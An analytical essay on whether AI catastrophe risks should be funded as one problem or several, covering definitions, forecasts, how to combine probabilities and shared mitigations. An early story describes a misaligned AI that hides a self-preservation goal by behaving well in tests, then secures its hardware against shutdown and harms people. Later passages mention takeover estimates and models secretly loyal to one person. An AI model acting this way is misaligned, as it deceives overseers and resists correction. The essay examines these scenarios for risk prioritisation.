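# Should AI catastrophe risks be prioritised as one risk or several?

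## What does "extinction risk from AI" group together?

Strictly, extinction risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence will kill all humans. In practice, people use the phrase more loosely, for several disasters with quite different causes. An AI system might escape its developers' control. A terrorist might use an AI model to design a virus. Rival states might race to build the most powerful AI, automate their weapons and unintentionally start a war. A small group might use AI to take power over everyone else and keep it. Each of these is a pathway, meaning a causal route from AI development to a catastrophe. The four pathways have quite different remedies, but they are often grouped under one name and sometimes funded from one budget.

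Whether they should share a budget is a practical question for anyone with limited money or staff. Take a foundation with a fixed sum to spend. It has three main options:

- One "AI risk" programme. Its staff compare every proposal with every other and fund whichever look best, even if all the money ends up on a single pathway.
- Four programmes, one for each pathway, with separate staff and budgets. Somebody has to fix the four budgets in advance, and a project that would help with all four has no obvious home.
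- One programme with reserved shares. Staff compare proposals freely for most of the money, but each pathway gets a guaranteed minimum.

### Four pathways, and how they differ

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, uses short stories to make some of these dangers concrete. Its story about misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals that its developers and users did not intend) begins with a company that trains a system to plan over long periods. The system develops a goal of self-preservation during training, but the company never notices because the system has also learned to behave well in tests. After release it is useful, and people trust it with more and more, until shutting it down would be extremely disruptive. It then secures some of its hardware against shutdown and starts to act on its own goals,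 harming or killing people who get in the way.

In their bioweapons story, a start-up shares a model for biological engineering with approved researchers, but the full model leaks onto the internet. An extremist group has tried for years to make a deadly virus but lacked the expertise, which the leaked model supplies. The virus has a long incubation period, so it spreads for months before anyone detects it, and it kills millions.

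Nobody in the arms race story acts out of malice. Military leaders on both sides would prefer less automation, but neither side trusts the other to hold back, so both give AI systems the authority to retaliate. One system malfunctions, mistakenly registers an attack and strikes. The other side's systems strike back, and the war is over before the people in charge have worked out how it began. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs wiped out a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. The market recovered quickly, but a war that escalated in the same way might do much more lasting damage.

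For power concentration (a small group using AI to gain and keep control over everyone else), they describe a mechanism instead of a story. Dictatorships have always needed many willing officials and are vulnerable when the dictator dies. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could do much of the officials' work, and an AI system that helps run the state does not age. A ruling party could therefore cancel an election, identify the organisers of every protest within hours, and still be in office centuries later.

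These four items differ in kind. A misaligned system or an engineered virus does the damage itself, while a race is a risk factor, a condition that raises the chance of catastrophes without being one. In the story, the war kills people, and the race is the reason both sides accepted the automation that led to it. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with hypothetical numbers. Military leaders might believe that automating their weapons carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of them, possibly leading to extinction, and that refusing to automate carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. If they see defeat as the end of their nation, they may well automate. Commercial rivalry can work in a similar way, for instance when a company saves money on information security and a dangerous model leaks. A foundation's grant to calm a race therefore mostly reduces other risks, and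 its value depends on how bad those risks are.

Power concentration is unusual for a different reason. It could last for ever and leave almost everyone alive.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Extinction is the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, such as an unending dictatorship. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) adopts a definition of this kind from Toby Ord and contrasts it with an older one by Nick Bostrom, which covers all "Earth-originating intelligent life", not only humans. On Bostrom's wording, the death of every human would arguably not be an existential catastrophe if thriving machines outlived them.

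A global catastrophe is harm on a world scale from which recovery is possible, though usage of this term varies more. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths, roughly a thousandth of the world's population, as an example of a catastrophe, and counts existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones. Two funders who both want to prevent "AI catastrophe" may therefore have very different events in mind.

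| Pathway | Extinction | Existential catastrophe without extinction | Global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | Possible, if the system kills or displaces everyone | Possible, if people survive but never regain control | Possible, if people stop the system after great harm |
| AI-made pathogen | Possible, but only if almost nobody escapes or survives infection | Possible, if civilisation never recovers | The likeliest of the three outcomes |
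| Arms race | Only by way of another event, such as a war or a misaligned system | Only by way of another event | Only by way of another event |
| Power concentration | Not part of the pathway | Yes, if the regime is permanent | Yes, if the regime does great harm and later falls |

The entry for pathogens is open to dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues think that engineered pandemics could threaten humanity's existence, because an attacker can design for both lethality and spread, and defenders react slowly. As an example of slow reaction, they the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. But a disease has to do far more than spread fast to kill everyone. They cite an estimate that the Black Death killed 200 million people, which they equate to four billion today. That toll would still leave about half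 of humanity alive, and the toll in their own bioweapons story is only in the millions.

The choice of definition affects how funders allocate money, even before anyone has estimated a probability. A funder who counts only extinction has no reason to spend anything on power concentration for its own sake and will probably discount pathogens heavily, while one who counts any event that kills millions will treat pathogens as a central concern.

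### The statement of May 2023

The best-known use of the single heading is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists. Leaders from Meta had not signed.

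The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks and to see how many others shared it. A short statement suited that aim because someone afraid of bioterrorism and someone afraid of rogue AI could both sign it. Kasirzadeh also signed, and later argued that the usual picture of a sudden AI takeover leaves out an important kind of catastrophe.

The sentence is much less helpful as a guide to dividing money. It lists AI and pandemics separately, but a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus belongs to both. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, included AI-made bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics in a list of "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI", which Bova quotes in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*. Nuclear war also overlaps with AI if the automated systems in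 the arms race story control nuclear missiles. A foundation that already runs a biosecurity programme cannot tell from such a list whether its biosecurity team or its AI team should handle AI-made pathogens. It could easily pay for the same work twice, or leave it undone because each team assumes the other is doing it.

Taken literally, the sentence also leaves out permanent dictatorship, which need not cause extinction. Hendrycks himself drew the boundary in different places. In the press release he listed malicious use and disempowerment among "immediate AI risks", separate from the threat to human existence, but the longer paper lists malicious use as one of the main sources of catastrophe. The two positions are compatible, because a risk can be immediate and also grow, but they would lead to different programmes.

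Pollsters have since borrowed the wording. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in a July 2023 poll, against about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. They put the same sentence to people attending a Harvard talk in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 89 who answered both before and after the talk, 93 percent agreed beforehand and 96 percent afterwards, though people who choose to attend such a talk are hardly typical. High agreement gives a funder some evidence that the public supports doing something, but doesn't show which pathway people had in mind. Kestin and Soares also asked respondents for the probability of extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so someone who expected everyone to die could give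 the same answer as someone who expected everyone to live under machine rule.

Newer warnings are often more specific than the headlines above them. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the researcher, Paul Christiano, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He was warning about one pathway, loss of control, which people could survive. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, has gone further and issued separate appeals for different risks. A 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Another text, from March 2026, concerns companies replacing people with AI and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions.

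### Sorting by cause or by speed

If one heading is too few, it is not obvious which ones should replace it. Hendrycks and colleagues sort the risks into four groups by cause. Malicious use is intentional harm. In an AI race, the cause lies in the environment, since competition pushes people into choices that nobody wants. Organisational risks are accidents, like those that destroyed the Challenger space shuttle and the Chernobyl reactor. With rogue AIs, the danger comes from the technology itself.

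This scheme appeals to a funder because each cause suggests who might act and how. Hendrycks and colleagues propose biosecurity, restricted access to dangerous models and legal liability against malicious use; regulation and international coordination against races; audits and better information security inside companies; and, for rogue AIs, a larger share of technical research. But the headings do not match the four pathways neatly. Bioweapons and power concentration both fall under malicious use, although a small group of extremists would be responsible for the first and possibly a government for the second. Organisational failure contributes to the pathways rather than being one itself, as when the leaked model in the bioweapons story reaches the extremists.

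Kasirzadeh sorts AI catastrophes by how they unfold. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and has one identifiable source, a superintelligent system with harmful goals. The stock example is a paperclip-making machine that takes over the world's resources to make more paperclips. An accumulative catastrophe builds from many smaller harms that weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Fake content has ruined public debate, criminals exploit insecure household devices, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, riots follow, mistrust blocks any joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

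Kasirzadeh recommends different institutions for the two types. The decisive type would be handled through central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, while a network of bodies would address the accumulative type by monitoring separate sectors and sharing data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. A funder who accepted this would support some work that few people would associate with "extinction risk", such as monitoring disinformation or job losses.

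It is harder to judge how much should go there. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. This is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but weaker evidence that the world could not recover, and the collapse would be existential only if it were permanent. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so a funder cannot yet tell how close any society is to one.

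The two schemes can classify the same event very differently. AI-assisted bioterrorism is a leading example of malicious use for Hendrycks and colleagues, but for Kasirzadeh it is one of many pressures that accumulate. Chin lists six risks, splits loss of control into a sudden and a gradual form, and has no separate heading for power concentration. After surveying other researchers' overviews, Chin describes their categories as "fairly subjective", which seems right. Governments and companies have added categories of their own.

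### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Charitable funders who want to do the most good per dollar usually rank problems by three properties. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how large a percentage increase one more dollar represents, which is greater when little money is going to the problem already. Multiplied together, they give the good done by an extra dollar:

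good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

How valuable extra funding looks depends on whether the funder treats AI risk as one problem or several. For example, two pathways might be equally important and equally tractable, with 10 percent more spending removing 1 percent of the risk in each. If one already receives $90 million a year and the other $10 million, an extra $1 million removes 1 percent of the neglected risk but only about 0.11 percent of the well-funded one. If the two are scored as a single problem, the extra $1 million is a 1 percent increase on $100 million and removes 0.1 percent of a problem twice the size, which is equivalent to 0.2 percent of one pathway. The combined score makes the neglected pathway look five times less rewarding than it is and the well-funded one nearly twice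 as rewarding, because it is accurate only if new money is divided in the same proportions as existing money. Staff inside a single AI programme can correct for this by looking at the pathways one by one, but a board that uses the combined score to compare "AI risk" with malaria or nuclear war cannot. Separate scores can also mislead, since a project that lowers several risks will look worse than it is if the funder credits it with only one of them.

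## Can the probabilities and harms of different pathways be added together?

A combined score for "AI risk" needs a combined probability, and people in the field often quote one, which they call p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines it as a best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and adds that there is no scientific way to work out the odds. A p(doom) of 12 percent might be a single gut feeling about everything that could go wrong, or it might be the sum of separate guesses about misalignment, pathogens and dictatorship, which is harder to justify than it looks.

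### What a total requires

Suppose a forecaster gives misaligned AI a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this century, an AI-made pathogen 3 percent and power concentration 4 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the three are related:

- They might exclude each other, so that at most one can happen. The total is then 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 percent.
- They might be independent, so that one happening makes the others neither more nor less likely. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.96, or about 88.5 percent, which leaves about 11.5 percent.
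- The pathogen and the power grab might happen only alongside a disaster from misaligned AI. The total is then 5 percent, because the largest figure already includes every bad future.

Whether the pathways are mutually exclusive or independent makes little difference when their probabilities are this low, since unlikely events rarely coincide by chance. Correlation can make a big difference because, if a race between developers weakens everyone's safeguards, several pathways become more likely to occur together. For the same individual estimates, the probability of at least one catastrophe then falls below 11.5 percent. For two events, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), and forecasters almost never estimate the last term.

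The plain sum always correctly gives the expected number of pathways that end in catastrophe, which is 0.12 in all three cases above. This number is useful for disasters that people can recover from, because two are roughly twice as bad as one. Extinction can only happen once, so a funder who wants to prevent it needs the probability that at least one pathway leads to it.

Risk categories often overlap. In Chin's scenario for sudden loss of control, a misaligned superintelligent system makes bioweapons, builds drones and wipes out humanity. A biosecurity team could reasonably count the same event under AI-made pathogens. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, expect most real AI disasters to combine several of their categories. In one of their examples, a malicious user corrupts a model's training, which produces a misaligned system.

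Researchers can define pathways so that they don't overlap. The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked 135 researchers, 75 of whom replied, to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". Because war was a separate scenario, the definition of misuse excluded any misuse during a war that would not have happened without AI. This is a sensible way to make the shares add up, but a biosecurity funder who looked only at the misuse figure would miss the risk of someone releasing a virus during such a war.

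The published results of that survey still don't add up to 100 percent. The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* gives median answers of 10 to 12.5 percent for each of the five scenarios and 20 percent for "other", which total between 70 and 82.5 percent, although every respondent was dividing up 100. This happens because medians, unlike means, don't have to sum to the whole. A researcher who puts 60 percent on one scenario raises its mean noticeably but may not move its median at all. The gap between mean and median can be large. In the 2023 survey from which Kestin and Soares adapted their question on extinction or permanent disempowerment, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Most forecasts are reported as medians, so adding them across pathways can easily produce too low a total even when the pathways are properly separate.

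Sometimes it isn't clear what a figure includes. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* lists what this might cover: AI systems that pursue their own goals, obedient systems that make terrible mistakes, obedient systems in the hands of a power-hungry group, and systems that unintentionally destabilise nuclear strategy. Adding a separate figure for AI-enabled dictatorship would count it twice if Ord meant all of these. If he meant only the first, 1 in 10 leaves dictatorship out and isn't the whole risk from AI. Ord also gives a separate estimate of 1 in 50 for "other" human-made risks, including dystopias, so he could have counted such a dictatorship there instead.

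*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic difficulty, which is that probability theory assumes a list of separate, describable events, and nobody has such a list for advanced AI. Medicine needed more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that let doctors count the injuries from a drug. Carpenter and colleagues want one team to write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters to estimate the probability and cost of each. Their model is a US government exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from a car bomb containing a specified amount of radioactive caesium at a specified street corner in Atlanta. Each round would add to the list of imagined disasters. Without that work, a total covers only the pathways that people have thought of so far.

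### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to quantify separate AI risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The 24 risks ranged from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people were eligible to rate each one.

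For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm that is harder to measure, such as a global collapse of democracy. They did this for a business-as-usual scenario, in which governments and organisations add no further safeguards against AI risks, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

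| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

(The 17 percent for misalignment comes from adding the reported fall of 8 points back to the 9 percent.)

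The order of the first column isn't reliable because the 95 percent intervals overlap, running from 16.9 to 26.4 percent for dangerous capabilities and from 12.1 to 24.8 percent for power centralisation. The second column is more interesting for a funder. Competitive dynamics, which covers races, drops by about 10 points and ends up below misalignment, while power centralisation drops by about 7. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are also the best placed to profit from it. But Saeri and colleagues warn against reading too much into the size of a fall, because a risk that starts higher has further to drop. All 24 risks stay above 5 percent even with mitigations.

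These probabilities can't be added. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had a chance of more than 10 percent, so their sum would be more than 180 percent. For the four risks with exact figures in the table, the chance that at least one happens is 77 percent if they are mutually exclusive, about 58 percent if they are independent, and 21.5 percent if the smaller ones happen only alongside the largest. Saeri and colleagues say that they did not assess the joint probability and that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated.

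They also say the categories overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" requires a person to use AI as a weapon, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what a system can do, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both, and a misaligned system that makes one belongs under dangerous capabilities and misalignment. The figure for competitive dynamics is even harder to separate from the rest, because a race is a risk factor that does most of its damage through the other risks.

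The threshold is also very far below extinction. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000. COVID-19 killed several times that many, and Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths, where the estimates for 2030 were only 0.01 to 0.35 percent. Part of the gap may be because the Delphi panel were specialists rating their own subjects, and Saeri and colleagues accept that such people may be unusually worried. So the study is decent evidence that informed people expect serious harm from several sources by 2030, but it provides almost no evidence about extinction.

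### Forecasts of extinction and of single pathways

The best-known forecasts of extinction come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. These totals cover all causes. For extinction from AI alone, the specialists' figure was about 3 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. The superforecasters put extinction from nuclear war at 0.074 percent and from engineered pathogens at 0.01 percent, both far below their figure for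 AI.

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war. This is because some forecasters are more pessimistic than others about everything, and it isn't evidence that the risks themselves are correlated. To find out whether an engineered pandemic would make an AI takeover more likely, someone would have to ask forecasters how the chance of a takeover would change if such a pandemic happened.

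*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either group's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project the following year, in which discussion also did little to bring opposing groups together. Its 22 participants included a "concerned" group, who put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and a "skeptical" group, who put it at 0.12 percent. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, whereas the wrong assumption about overlap changes the total in the example with 5, 3 and 4 percent by a factor of 2.4 at most. For a funder deciding whether to spend anything on AI risk, which group is right therefore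 matters far more than whether the probabilities were added correctly. Overlap matters more once the funder has decided to spend and is choosing between pathways.

Those forecasts are old by the standards of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to a new panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers for two scenarios. If AI progress is slow and the technology remains a capable assistant, the experts' median probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity is 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the medians are 1 percent and 10 percent. In that second scenario, the experts' median for a catastrophe of the same size from any cause by 2100 is 15 percent.

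In the rapid world, the panel's median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Panelists who gave a larger share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while those who gave a smaller share thought the other dangers were substantial on their own. They disagree partly about how to classify catastrophes, since one forecaster may count a pandemic from an AI-designed virus as an AI catastrophe and another as a biological one.

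The Delphi study can be checked against another panel's estimates of the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. That panel's median expert said 62 percent by 2050, but at most one in four by 2031. The Delphi experts gave almost as much, 21.5 percent by 2030, to dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold for deaths was much higher and their threshold for financial damage was the same. The likelier explanation seems to be that the Delphi panel was more worried, but both panels could be right if the 24 Delphi risks overlap almost completely, or if the Delphi experts were mostly thinking of damage to things like democracy and privacy.

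The 2026 panel did not split its catastrophe figure by pathway. The closest estimate for pathogens comes from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if large language models, the technology behind chatbots, gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. If those annual risks stayed constant, the risks over five years would be about 1.5 percent and 7.3 percent.

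The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a later randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also said that the likelihood of an outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. This kind of forecast is probably the most useful to a funder, because it covers one pathway and people can update it when they get new experimental results.

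For power concentration, the 2026 panel forecast something much milder than permanent dictatorship. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040, as measured by the Economist Intelligence Unit's index. Countries can also move back up that index. The three forecasts therefore concern an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, a change of category in a democracy index, and the death of a tenth of humanity. They can't sensibly be added, even if we knew exactly how they were correlated.

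### How splitting a question changes the answer

Adding separate estimates has another problem, which comes from psychology. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. In their model, each description has a level of support, s, which is roughly how much evidence comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

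s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If someone splits A into the cases A₁ and A₂, the support for the two cases, taken separately, comes to at least as much as the support for A:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

When people estimate the probabilities of the separate ways an event could happen, their estimates often add up to more than the probability they give to the whole event. Psychologists call dividing an event this way "unpacking". It seems to raise the total because a list reminds people of cases they had overlooked and makes each one more vivid.

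In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students how likely different causes were for a randomly chosen death in the United States. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average of 58 percent, while the averages from those who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately added up to 73 percent. For unnatural causes, the figure was 32 percent as a whole and 53 percent when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately.

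More than 90 percent of American deaths at the time were natural. Splitting the question made the students' estimates more accurate for natural deaths and less accurate for unnatural ones, so neither format is generally more accurate. Splitting doesn't always raise the total either. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people can give a lower probability when the listed examples are atypical. A questionnaire that illustrated "extinction from AI" with only far-fetched stories might have that effect.

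Question format might also affect AI forecasts. The Delphi experts judged 24 risks one by one, a format that tends to inflate the total, while someone who gives a single p(doom) uses a format that tends to shrink it. But nobody appears to have published a direct test on AI risk, so the size of the effect is unknown, and even its direction is a guess. Researchers could easily test this by asking one group for the chance of extinction from AI and another for the chance from each pathway, with the same deadline, the same definition of extinction, and an instruction to count each possible future under only one pathway.

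There is evidence that the format of a question can greatly change people's estimates of extinction risk. As part of the 2022 tournament project, researchers also surveyed the public, and some respondents answered in odds ("1 in 1,000") instead of percentages. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a reader pointed out that estimates of extinction were about a million times lower when given in odds. A member of the institute's staff replied that the size of the effect had surprised them, but they thought it was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or firmer views. This effect comes from number format, so it isn't evidence about unpacking, but it suggests that small differences between two surveys of AI risk deserve little attention unless the questions had the same wording.

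### Adding up the harms

Adding harms together also requires a common measure of harm, which for insurers is money. In the simplest insurance model that Carpenter and colleagues describe, the loss over a period is the sum of the losses from the N events that happen, X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N. Every Z has to be in the same unit, and the model draws them all from the same distribution. That is reasonable for house fires, but it is hard to see how losses from a cyberattack and a permanent dictatorship could follow the same distribution.

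The Delphi scale shows how difficult it is to create a common measure. It puts a million deaths and authoritarian lock-in, meaning a regime that nobody can remove, at the same top level. Saeri and colleagues admit that the two may not be equal, and suggest that lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths. Weapons and cyberattacks had a 21.0 percent chance of catastrophe, and power centralisation 18.0 percent. If every catastrophe of the first kind meant a million deaths and every one of the second kind meant a lock-in as bad as 100 million, the expected harm would be 210,000 deaths for weapons and cyberattacks and the equivalent of 18 million for power centralisation, over 80 times as much. The real ratio is surely smaller, because the power centralisation heading also covers unfair distribution of wealth and some experts may have had a $100 billion loss in mind, but we can't tell how much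 smaller from the published percentages.

The ranking of the worst outcomes depends mainly on how much weight people give to future generations. In a simple example, 8 billion people are alive today and another 100 billion will be born if nothing goes wrong. Extinction kills the 8 billion and prevents the 100 billion from being born. A permanent dictatorship kills nobody but reduces the value of every life from now on by a tenth. A third outcome kills a billion people, but the world then recovers fully. The table shows each loss in billions of lives.

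| Who counts | Extinction | Permanent dictatorship | A billion deaths | Worst to least bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | 8 | 0.8 | 1 | Extinction, a billion deaths, dictatorship |
| Everyone, including people who would never be born | 108 | 10.8 | 1 | Extinction, dictatorship, a billion deaths |
| People alive today, and future people only if they will actually exist | 8 | 10.8 | 1 | Dictatorship, extinction, a billion deaths |

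Very little concern for the future is enough to change the first order to the second. If a future life counts for a fraction w of a present one, the dictatorship's harm is 0.8 + 10w, which exceeds 1 when w is above 2 percent. This threshold depends heavily on how bad the regime is. If the regime takes away only a hundredth of the value of each life, w has to be above 92 percent. If life under the regime were worse than no life at all, the dictatorship would be worse than extinction in every row.

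Many people find the view in the third row natural. On this view, nobody is harmed by never being born, but someone who grows up under a dictatorship is harmed. A well-known difficulty for this view is the non-identity problem. A permanent dictatorship would change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so the people born under it could not have had better lives without it, because they would not have existed.

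A single p(doom) doesn't show how likely or how harmful each pathway is. Two forecasters might both say 10 percent, one meaning a 9 percent chance of extinction and a 1 percent chance of permanent dictatorship, and the other meaning the reverse. If only people alive today count, the expected loss is 0.73 billion lives on the first forecast and about a fifth of that, 0.15 billion, on the second. On the view in the third row, the second forecast is worse, with an expected loss of 1.05 billion compared with 0.83 billion. A funder who knows only that both forecasters said 10 percent can't tell whether to worry more about misaligned AI or permanent dictatorship.

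Real surveys have the same problem. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* gives a median of 25 percent among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, all of whom were there because they already took such risks seriously. Several of them separated the two outcomes in their comments. One put extinction below 10 percent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

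In the discussion below the results, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35 percent. He also said he mostly agreed with another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated that a takeover would have a 25 percent chance of causing literal extinction within 300 years and would, on average, kill about half of the people alive. Multiplying 35 percent by 25 percent gives a chance of extinction of roughly 9 percent. That leaves a chance of about 26 percent for a takeover that some humans survive, and a funder would still need to know what the survivors' lives would be like.

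## What do the pathways share, and which measures act on several at once?

Even if researchers estimate each pathway separately, a funder could sensibly pay for all four from one budget. The best reason is that the pathways start with the same few companies, which compete with each other and build the most capable models quickly. A grant that makes those companies more careful might lower the risk of a misaligned system, an AI-made pathogen and a dictatorship at once. A funder who splits the money by pathway may overlook that combined benefit.

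### Shared drivers

The most general driver is how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score on its index of AI capabilities became 90 percent faster in April 2024. A model that knows more biology is more useful to a terrorist, and one that plans better is harder to control. A big jump in ability is also more useful than a small one to a government that wants to dominate its rivals or its own citizens. Meanwhile, laws and treaties take years to negotiate.

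AI systems that do AI research could speed this up further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the safeguards the company thinks models need as they become more capable. One threshold covers models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic warns that beyond this point all the other threats in the policy could develop very quickly.

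Competition is the second driver. As Saeri and colleagues point out, a developer that slows down to restrict dangerous capabilities or protect its model from theft bears the burden itself, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. An arms race, itself one of the four pathways, therefore makes the other three more dangerous.

Having few developers makes power concentration more likely, because few people control the technology, but it also gives governments fewer companies to inspect. Saeri and colleagues note that a single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard built into that model could in principle reduce many risks at once. The experts in their study rated all 24 risks lower in the scenario with cost-effective mitigations. This is weak evidence for broad measures, because the study didn't specify the mitigations. Each expert may have imagined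 a different package, and a package of 24 targeted measures would also have lowered all 24 risks.

### Four measures and how they would work

The measures usually proposed against several risks at once are securing model weights, testing before release, reporting incidents and slowing development. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

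| Measure | Misaligned AI | AI-made pathogen | Arms race | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Stops outsiders from running unmonitored copies, but does little about a system that misbehaves inside the company | Stops attackers from stealing a model and removing its safeguards | Stops rivals from catching up by theft, with uncertain effects on how hard they race | Stops a would-be dictator from stealing a model, but not one who already controls it |
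| Pre-release testing | May reveal deception, unless the system behaves well only in tests | Shows how much a model helps with dangerous biology | Little effect unless competitors must test too | May reveal a model secretly loyal to one person, but not what its owner plans to do with it |
| Incident reporting | Near misses warn other developers what to look for | Helps companies recognise the same attacker or method | Gives rivals some shared facts about the dangers | Can expose insiders who abuse their access |
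| Slower development | Gives researchers longer to study each generation of models | Gives governments longer to prepare defences | Eases the race if rivals slow down too | Gives legislatures longer to create checks on those who control AI |

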